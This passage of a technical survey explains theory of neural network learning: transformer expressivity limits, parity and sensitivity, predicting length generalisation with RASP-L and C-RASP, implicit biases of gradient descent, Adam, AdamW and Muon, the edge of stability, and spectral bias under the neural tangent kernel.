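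### Attention and the limits of one pass

The transformer is the architecture behind most language models. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each position. In an attention step, position *i* gives every position *j* a score *a*(*i*, *j*), turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information *v*(*j*) from those positions:

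output(*i*) = Σⱼ α(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*), where α(*i*, *j*) = exp *a*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ exp *a*(*i*, *k*)

A small network then processes each position separately. One attention step and one such network make up a layer. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, so a model with 30 layers does 30 rounds of computation in sequence, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, under limits on numerical precision, such a model can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ (cited in Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*). TC⁰ contains the functions that circuits can compute when the number of layers is fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.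 Each gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

Counting and addition are in TC⁰, but many tasks that seem to require sequential steps are outside it if the widely believed conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Another example is working out which of five cups hides a ball after a list of swaps. A fixed number of layers may be enough for short lists, but not for lists of every length if the conjecture is true.

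A language model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. It produces one token per pass and reads that token as input to the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens performs 1,000 passes in sequence. In the cup task, it can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to work out only one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that if the number of steps may grow as a power of the input length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

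### Parity and sensitivity

These bounds rule out some functions but do not show which of the others a transformer will learn. The standard example is parity, which extends exclusive-or to any number of bits by testing whether the number of ones is odd or even. Parity is in TC⁰, because a circuit can count the ones and look up the answer.

According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute parity if each attention step picks out a single position. Attention in real transformers averages over positions, which makes counting possible. Chiang and Cholak (2022) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computed parity, but found that gradient descent could not reach such a solution in practice.

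Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap with average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's answer, averaged over all strings of *n* bits. Any flip changes parity, so its average sensitivity is *n*. Majority, which is true when more than half of the bits are ones, is less sensitive. With three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, while two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. With 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority only about 8, because a single flip changes the majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Majority's average sensitivity grows roughly as √*n*.

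Attention is well suited to computing majority. Averaging 101 bits gives about 0.495 for 50 ones and 0.505 for 51, and the network only has to detect whether the average is above one half. To compute parity from the same average, the network has to give opposite outputs at 0.495 and 0.505, switch back at 0.515, and keep alternating across the whole range. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links this oscillation to high curvature in the loss.

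A transformer can still tell such close values apart by means of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. When the numbers are almost equal, rescaling magnifies the small differences between them. Unfortunately, it also magnifies small errors in the weights. To measure this effect, Hahn and Rofin add a small random change Δ to the parameters θ and average the squared change in the output *T*:

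sharpness = average of (*T*(*x*; θ + Δ) − *T*(*x*; θ))²

They code the two answers as 1 and −1. For long inputs and sufficiently wide networks, they prove that sharpness cannot fall much below the average sensitivity divided by *n*. For parity this is *n*/*n* = 1, which is also the error of a model that always answers 0. However small the change to the weights, it will cause that much error on long enough inputs. For majority, the lower bound is about √*n*/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

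The parity solution is very sharp, meaning that small changes to the model's weights greatly increase the loss. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, using ten random starts for each function and length and discarding runs that did not converge. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with input length. For majority and two other functions of low sensitivity, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

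They also tested the bias on functions with no pattern. They assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had the models label all the strings. The completed tables had lower average sensitivity than the originals, meaning that the answers changed less when one bit was flipped. The training data held no information about the missing answers, so the lower sensitivity came from the models' bias.

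The theory describes the loss landscape but not the route that training takes through it, and its theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs. It also covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas in most language models a position cannot attend to later ones. Still, it correctly predicts that intermediate steps help with parity. If a model writes down the running parity after each bit, every new symbol depends only on the previous running parity and the next bit. Sensitivity per step stays low, and Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even at lengths of around 300. TC⁰ alone could not explain why a scratchpad helps, since a transformer can in principle compute parity in one pass.

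Recurrent networks, an older architecture, do not have this problem. They read the input one symbol at a time and update an internal state, which can hold the running parity. According to Hahn and Rofin, they learn parity easily and then handle longer strings correctly.

### Predicting length generalisation

A model that computes parity for 40 bits but not for 50 has not learned parity. Length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than any in the training data, is therefore a good test of whether a model has learned a general method.

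In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a transformer will length-generalise, meaning that it will work on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and it forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to length-generalise if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

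| Task | Short RASP-L program found | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Near perfect at 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying a string without repeats | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | No | Various | Failure |
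| Addition | No | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks look almost identical, but repeated symbols change how the model can solve them. When no symbol repeats, it can find the symbol it just wrote in the original string and copy the next one. If the string contains only *a* and *b*, however, that search finds many matches, so the model has to track exact positions.

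Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of some tasks to test whether the results would change as predicted. With a suitable scratchpad and position markers, parity has a short program, and every model trained on up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate on 50 bits. For finding the most frequent symbol, they designed a scratchpad that looks natural to people but needs a longer program, and it made the models worse. This result is stronger evidence than the table, because someone who expected intermediate steps to help in general would have predicted the opposite.

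Zhou and colleagues also trained a transformer to decide whether all of 20 bits were ones, using data in which the last five always were. A model that ignored those five bits would have fitted the data perfectly. Yet when they put zeros among the last five bits, the transformer still answered every case correctly. A rule that checks all 20 bits takes one line of RASP-L, and leaving out five makes the program more complicated. By polynomial degree, another common measure of simplicity, the 15-bit rule is simpler. A preference for simple functions therefore predicts little unless simplicity is defined by a measure that suits the architecture.

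The weak point of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Huang and colleagues addressed this with Yang and Chiang's more formal language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts the positions that meet some condition, adds or subtracts the counts, and compares them. For majority, it counts the ones and the zeros and checks which number is larger. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with some added information about positions.

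They also proved a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and has the lowest, or nearly the lowest, penalty for depth, large weights and similar features. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then beyond some value of *n* the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*. This holds because the penalty leaves only finitely many methods to choose from, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on some training input. Real training does not follow this procedure and uses only a sample of the possible inputs.

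The predictions nevertheless matched real training. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them at lengths 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The models generalised to the longer strings only on the 13 languages with programs. One of the four languages they failed on consists of strings of *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last symbol other than *e* is *b*. A person would find this rule trivial, and recurrent networks did well on all 17 languages.

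Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They found an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program and applied it to 125 languages. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 500. Models for languages with C-RASP programs stayed close to perfect, while the others usually failed soon after length 50. When they repeated the experiment on 100 of the languages with ten times as much training data, the results were the same.

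The language of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* has a C-RASP program, but replacing *bbaa* with *aabb* gives a language that has none. In the first language, the opening letter of a block identifies the block, and running totals are enough to check the string. In the second, both blocks begin with *a*, and totals over the whole string no longer show which block is in progress. Yang and colleagues report that length generalisation differed sharply between the two.

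For each language, they took the network sizes and learning rates that gave perfect results at the training lengths, and chose the combination that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five successful runs. The successes therefore show that some configuration generalises, but a single training run may not. The failures are stronger evidence, because the search for a good configuration favoured success.

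The design of the task may matter as well. Li and Cotterell (2025) concluded that transformers generalise only on a class of languages smaller than C-RASP. Yang and colleagues suspect that they reached this conclusion because they tested too few cases, since only three of their languages fell between that class and C-RASP. But Yang and colleagues also point out that Li and Cotterell trained models to accept or reject whole strings, while their own models predicted the state after each symbol. Yang and colleagues also removed position information from their models. The prediction is therefore best established for models trained to predict the state after each symbol without position information.

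Even where the theory guarantees generalisation, engineers usually can't use it to work out how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general. A restricted version, equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision, has a bound, but it is exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) lists this problem among the open problems of the C-RASP framework, but rates the framework as the most predictive account known to its researchers.

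Other groups now use C-RASP to make predictions about more practical tasks. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), for example, applies it to checking whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, and predicts failure wherever the task includes parity or remembering the latest relevant symbol. It is less clear whether the same limits apply to large pretrained models. Yang and colleagues cite *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) as evidence that they do, but left pretrained models out of their own experiments because those models' abilities depend on the prompt format and the training data.

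## Which solution the optimiser reaches when many fit the data

Take a linear model with two weights, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with the output 5. The model fits the example exactly whenever

*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5

and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The loss, half the squared error, is zero for all of them, so the choice among them is a matter of implicit bias.

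### One equation and three answers

The error is *r* = *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5, and the gradient of the loss is *r* times (1, 2), so gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, every point on the path has the form (*a*, 2*a*). Fitting the data requires *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, so 5*a* = 5 and training ends at (1, 2). Any other solution has the form (1, 2) + *c*(2, −1) with *c* ≠ 0. Because (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, the squared length of that solution is 5 + 5*c*², which is greater than 5. Gradient descent has therefore reached the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), although the loss does not include this norm.

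Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Here both signs agree, so the weights rise together along (1, 1) until *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, which gives (5/3, 5/3). The steps must shrink near the end, or the weights will keep jumping across the solution. No solution has a smaller maximum entry, because if neither weight exceeds *m*, then *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ is at most 3*m*, so *m* must be at least 5/3.

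The third method is gradient descent again, but on a small network that writes each weight as a difference of squares, *w*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ² − *v*ⱼ². This network can represent exactly the same functions as before. Let all four parameters start at a small value α. The gradient for *u*ⱼ is 2*rx*ⱼ*u*ⱼ, so each *u* grows at a rate proportional to its current size, and *u*₂ grows twice as fast as *u*₁ in relative terms because its input is twice as large. With very small steps, the weights follow

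*w*₁ = α²(eˢ − e⁻ˢ) and *w*₂ = α²(e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ)

where *s* increases from zero until the equation holds. If α is tiny, *w*₂ does nearly all the work before *w*₁ has grown noticeably. Starting at α = 0.01, training ends at about (0.016, 2.49). As α shrinks further, the end point approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Method | Final weights | What the solution minimises | Prediction for (1, 0) |
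|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | Largest entry | 5/3 |
| Gradient descent on differences of squares, tiny start | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values | 0 |

### Least squares and the starting point

The result for gradient descent holds for least squares in general. When many weight settings fit the data exactly, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, provided that its steps are small enough for it to converge. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights are always such a sum too, and only one exact fit has that form. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that this end point does not change with momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, or with training on random batches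 of examples. If a table contains the same column twice, the two copies receive identical gradients, so gradient descent splits the weight equally between them, as ridge regression does.

The solution with the smallest norm may not be the function that a person would call simplest. Suppose an engineer fits a cubic, *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*x*² + *b*₃*x*³, to the three points from the earlier examples. The curves that fit, *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), have the coefficients −6*c*, 1 + 11*c*, −6*c* and *c*. Setting *c* = 0 gives a straight line, but the sum of the squared coefficients is smallest at *c* = −11/194. Gradient descent that starts with every coefficient at zero therefore approaches a curve that predicts 3.66 at *x* = 4 and −18.6 at *x* = 10. The line needs a coefficient of 1 on *x*, and spreading that weight over several powers gives a smaller norm.

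A different starting point leads to a different solution. From (2, −1), gradient descent on the single equation still moves along (1, 2), but it ends at (3, 1) and predicts 3 for the input (1, 0). In general, it ends at the solution closest to where it began. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can remove this dependence. Simon and colleagues describe the limit of infinitesimal decay and unlimited training time, in which training first minimises the loss and then minimises the norm among the settings that achieve that loss.

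In the network built from squares, the scale of the starting values also affects which solution training reaches. Since *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ both start at α, the network initially computes *f* = 0 for any α. Training then leads to about (1.00, 2.00) for α = 10, (0.92, 2.04) for α = 1 and (0.16, 2.42) for α = 0.1. When α is large, small relative changes in the parameters are enough to fit the example, so the network trains almost like the plain linear model. Woodworth and colleagues (2020) described how, as α shrinks, models of this kind move from minimising the Euclidean norm, an example of lazy training, to minimising the sum of absolute values, an example of rich training.

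Less is known when the factors are matrices. According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues studied models that write a matrix as a product of two others. They conjectured that gradient descent finds the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values, but only if the starting values and steps are both infinitesimally small. They could not say which matrix it finds for realistic starting values and steps.

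### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers usually train on a logistic loss, or on cross-entropy, its extension to more than two classes. If the two labels are *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the margin of an example is *z* = *y*(*w*·*x*), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), keeps falling as *z* grows but never reaches zero. If some *w* classifies every training example correctly, doubling *w* lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The label the model assigns depends only on the direction of *w*.

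Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + ρ(*t*)

where *t* is the number of steps and *ŵ* is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(*t*) grows much more slowly than log *t*, so the direction of the weights approaches that of *ŵ*. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one a support vector machine looks for explicitly. For two inputs, it places the boundary through the origin as far as possible from the nearest training point. The theorem requires data that a linear rule can separate, a loss that falls off exponentially and a small enough step size. It holds for any starting point, unlike the result for least squares.

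This happens because examples with small margins come to dominate the gradient. When an example's margin z is large, its gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ᶻ. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first contributes about e² ≈ 7 times as much as the second. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24 and the ratio rises to e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually the examples closest to the decision boundary determine the direction of the weights almost alone. According to Soudry and colleagues, follow-up work found that losses with heavier, polynomial tails don't lead to the maximum-margin direction.

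Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/*t*, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log *t*. After a thousand steps, halving the distance takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studied whether variable step sizes could speed up convergence, and Soudry and colleagues report that normalising the gradient improves the rate to log *t*/√*t*.

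Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the error rate on held-back images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. According to the theory, both can happen because the model becomes more confident in all its predictions as the weights grow, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An engineer who stopped training when the held-back loss began to rise would have stopped too early. But the gain in accuracy after pass 400 was small, and the network was well outside the theorem's conditions, so the experiment only illustrates the theory.

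Lyu and Li (2020) extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number *k* multiplies the output by *k*ᴸ for some fixed *L*. The network built from squares is an example, with *L* = 2. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises the result as showing that any direction the parameters approach satisfies the first-order conditions of the maximum-margin problem, known as the KKT conditions. Like the condition that a function has zero slope at its minimum, these hold at the best solution but may also hold at others.

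This result concerns the norm of the parameters, and what that norm implies about the function depends on the architecture. If *w*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ² − *v*ⱼ², the smallest possible value of *u*ⱼ² + *v*ⱼ² for a given *w*ⱼ is |*w*ⱼ|, so a small Euclidean norm in the parameters means a small sum of absolute values in the weights *w*. For most nonlinear networks, nobody knows what a small parameter norm implies about the function.

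### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Engineers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common alternative, keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. It changes the parameter by −η*m*/√*v*. If the gradient hardly varies from step to step, *m*/√*v* is close to 1 or −1, and Adam acts much like sign descent.

Soudry and colleagues tested Adam on a small linear problem with one of its two inputs multiplied by 20. After two million passes through the data, gradient descent was heading towards the maximum-margin direction, as the theorem predicts, while Adam had settled on a different one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) later proved that Adam on linear models maximises the margin relative to the largest weight, which matches the sign-descent result. Gronich and Vardi extended this to homogeneous networks with smooth activations.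 Their proof covers training with the gradient over the whole dataset, infinitesimal steps and a decaying learning rate, and assumes that the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin.

Wang and colleagues (2021) had earlier proved that a version of Adam maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. The results differ because their version includes the small constant that practical versions add to √*v* to avoid dividing by zero. As the model fits the data, the gradients shrink until this constant is much larger than √*v*. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent with a different learning rate. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run. That seems the better approximation for any run that stops while the gradients are still large.

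AdamW adds weight decay to Adam by multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. Adam's part of the step moves a weight by about η at most, while the decay moves it by ηλ|*w*|, so the two balance at |*w*| = 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW with full-dataset gradients converges, it converges to a KKT point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. The result requires that the learning rate never increases and that its sum over all steps is infinite.

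For the single equation, λ = 1 caps both weights at 1. The best weights within that cap are (1, 1), so the model predicts 3 for its training example instead of 5. With λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, and many exact solutions fall within it, including (1, 2), (5/3, 5/3) and (0, 2.5). The theorem allows all of these, so it does little to predict which solution AdamW will reach when the cap is loose.

Muon, a newer optimiser also used for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix *G* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and *U* and *V* hold the corresponding directions. In its ideal form, Muon replaces the gradient *G* with *UV*ᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1, much as sign descent sets every nonzero entry to 1 or −1. The norm that corresponds to Muon is the largest singular value, called the spectral norm, while for sign descent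 it is the largest absolute entry. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proved that ideal Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm in linear classification. Gronich and Vardi proved a corresponding result for smooth homogeneous networks, using the largest spectral norm of any layer.

A real implementation only approximates *UV*ᵀ, because the exact calculation is slow for large matrices. It divides the gradient by its size plus a constant ε, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with these two changes Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent in linear classification. This is the maximum-margin solution for the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm applied to all the entries of a matrix.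 As with Adam, this happens because once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the polynomial acts almost like multiplication by a constant.

The simplest test used one example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. The ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second is 2 under gradient descent and 1 under ideal Muon. With ε above zero, the ratio for practical Muon approached 2 over 500,000 steps, and sooner when ε was larger. With ε = 0 and five applications of the standard polynomial, the ratio stays between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller diagonal entry gets the larger weight.

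The proof has little bearing on ordinary training runs. For logistic loss without momentum, it requires a step size of at most 4ε/(*R*²*u*), where *R* is the size of the largest input and *u* is about 485 for the standard polynomial. With the default ε and *R* = 1, that is less than one billionth. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the toy experiments approached the predicted limit with far larger steps. But ε matters only once the gradient has fallen to around 10⁻⁷. Until then, the five-step approximation probably affects Muon's path more. Wu and colleagues leave nonlinear networks and random batches to future work.

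### The edge of stability

Most of these results assume small steps, and how small they must be depends on the curvature of the loss. In the plain linear model with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, the curvature along (1, 2) is 5, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. At η = 0.1 the error halves. At η = 0.3 it changes sign at every step but still halves in size. At η = 0.5 it changes sign and grows by half, so training diverges. The error shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness, and according to classical theory, gradient descent works only where the sharpness stays below 2/η.

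In this linear model the sharpness is constant, but in a neural network it changes with the parameters. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which a small image transformer was trained with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until the loss went up. The sharpness then dropped below 200 and the swings died down, whereas classical theory predicts divergence. This cycle repeated, and for the rest of the run the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

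A result by Damian and colleagues (2023) explains what pulls the sharpness down. Let *w̄* be the centre of the swings, *u* the sharpest direction, *x* the current displacement along it and *S* the sharpness. Expanding the gradient around *w̄* gives

∇*L*(*w̄* + *xu*) ≈ ∇*L*(*w̄*) + *xSu* + ½*x*²∇*S*(*w̄*)

The second term causes the swings, but it averages out because *x* alternates between positive and negative. The third term contains *x*², so it doesn't average out. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the swings grow.

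Cohen and colleagues average over the swings to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

d*w*/d*t* = −η[∇*L*(*w*) + ½σ²∇*S*(*w*)]

Here σ² stands for the average of *x*². While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η and would otherwise keep rising, they set

σ² = 2⟨∇*S*, −∇*L*⟩ / ‖∇*S*‖²

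which is the only value that holds it there. The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an inner product, so the numerator measures how strongly lowering the loss would raise the sharpness. The penalty on sharpness is thus an implicit bias that comes from the step size. When several directions reach the limit together, a matrix takes the place of σ².

Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training runs on six small architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a recurrent network, using part of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The flow generally stayed close to the actual parameters over long stretches of training, while plain gradient flow drifted away once the run reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average squared size of the swings in each unstable direction. These matches are much stronger evidence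 for the central flow than a correct prediction of final accuracy would be, since many different paths could lead to the same accuracy.

The match is worse at large learning rates, after big spikes and in networks with ReLU activations, which have a sharp corner at zero. It is also often worse for cross-entropy than for squared error. The derivation is informal, and it takes the initial rise in sharpness as given because nobody has a full explanation for it. Calculating the flow also takes so much computing power that Cohen and colleagues could use only small networks.

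The step size can change which solution gradient descent reaches. Take the network built from squares again, at the solution (0, 2.5). For this network, the sharpness at a solution is

4(*u*₁² + *v*₁²) + 16(*u*₂² + *v*₂²)

which is at least 4|*w*₁| + 16|*w*₂|. At (0, 2.5) this lower bound is 40. With η = 0.0625, the limit 2/η is 32, so gradient descent cannot settle there, however small its starting values. It can settle only where 4|*w*₁| + 16|*w*₂| is at most 32. Combined with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, this requires *w*₁ to be at least 2. If the run settles at all, its prediction for the input (1, 0) is therefore at least 2, whereas very small steps from a tiny start lead to a prediction near 0.

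This calculation was possible because the network has a simple formula. For a large network, the central flow shows that a larger step size keeps training in regions of lower sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not show how this affects what the network learns. They also found that with RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser equivalent to Adam without momentum, the swings steer training towards regions where the optimiser can take larger steps. When they switched off this effect in the flow, training moved into sharper regions and slowed down.

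### Training for about one pass

Large language models don't meet most of the conditions of the end-point theorems. Simon and colleagues mention models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. If such a model goes through its data about once, almost every batch is new to it. It also can't reach zero loss, because the same words can have different continuations. If one copy of a sentence opening continues with "yes" and another with "no", no setting of the weights gives both copies a positive margin. The maximum-margin theorems assume data that the model can classify perfectly, so they don't apply.

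Even where the maximum-margin theorem applies, a run of a million steps may still be some way from the limit, because the convergence rate is 1/log *t*. The theorem about AdamW assumes that the step sizes add up to infinity, which can't happen in a real run with a finite number of steps. Ordinary transformers also fail the homogeneity condition. A residual connection adds a layer's input, unchanged, to its output, so multiplying all the parameters by *k* doesn't multiply the final output by a fixed power of *k*.

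Training on random batches instead of the whole dataset has more varied effects. In linear classification, Soudry and colleagues saw a similar bias with random batches, and later work proved it. But for Adam, Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Baek and colleagues (2025) that going through the data in batches can lead to a different solution from using all of it at once, even in a linear model. Cohen and colleagues report that random batches strengthen the pressure towards low sharpness. They don't know whether a smooth path like the central flow exists in that setting, and their method doesn't yet cover momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites later work on both problems.

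Some of the reasoning applies even when training stops before reaching an end point, such as after one pass through the data. When gradient descent trains a linear model from zero, the weights at every step are a weighted sum of the inputs seen so far, so a direction that no input covers keeps its starting value. Similarly, if a language model stores separate lists of numbers for reading and for predicting tokens, the list for reading a token that never appears in the training text receives no gradient. It keeps its random starting values, apart from any weight decay. The edge of stability also occurs during training. Researchers have observed it on large datasets and, in a modified form, with random batches, so it is more likely than the margin theorems to matter for a large model trained once through its data.

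## Which patterns a neural network learns first

When a model makes a single pass through its data, the patterns it has learned by the end of training depend on the order in which it learns them. Theorists can calculate this order exactly for some simplified networks. The most widely used simplification makes the network linear in its parameters.

### The neural tangent kernel

As long as the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output for an input *x* changes roughly in proportion to the change in the parameters:

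*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for *x* at the start of training. A linearised network follows this formula exactly. Its output is linear in θ, though it can still be a complicated function of *x*. As in least squares, gradient descent with small steps therefore finds the exact fit closest to θ₀.

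Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a training input *x*′ whose output is too high by *r*. The step changes the parameters by −η*r*∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀), so the output for another input *x* changes by −η*rK*(*x*, *x*′), where

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a linearised network, the kernel stays the same throughout training. In a very wide network, it also hardly depends on the random starting values, so one can calculate it from the architecture before training.

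For a whole training set, the kernel values form a square table *K* with one row and one column per example. Under squared loss and very small steps, the list of errors *r* changes at the rate d*r*/d*t* = −*Kr*. The table has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are patterns of errors that *K* only multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. The error along each eigenvector therefore shrinks separately:

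*r*(*t*) = *r*(0) exp(−λ*t*)

The error falls to 1% of its original value after ln(100)/λ time units, where λ is the eigenvalue. That is about 4.6 units for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 460 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

Two very similar training inputs might have kernel values of 0.505 for each input with itself and 0.495 for the pair. Their kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.01. If the correct outputs are 3 and 1 and both outputs start at 0, the network returns about 2.0 and 1.9 after 4.6 time units. It has learned the average of the two correct outputs but almost nothing about the difference between them, which takes a hundred times as long to learn.

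### Spectral bias

A pattern that varies slowly gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so it usually has a larger eigenvalue than one that varies rapidly. As a result, networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns first, which researchers call spectral bias. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training converges along separate directions, each at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the kernel. They also showed that overparameterised networks learn smoother functions more easily when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

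In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. Rahaman and colleagues infer that the parameter settings that express high frequencies fill only a small volume of parameter space. Singular learning theory studies such volumes in general.

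They also added artificial noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Slowly varying noise made the network worse on held-back digits, because it learned the noise along with the true pattern. Rapidly varying noise hardly affected the best score. In one run the network matched the true labels around step 200 and fitted the noise only later, so stopping training then would have avoided most of the noise.

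Spectral bias also depends on how the data lie in the space of possible inputs. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated curved surface within that space. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in larger image classifiers, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, lower frequencies are not always better, since changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones near the examples of each class.

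### A fixed budget of learnability

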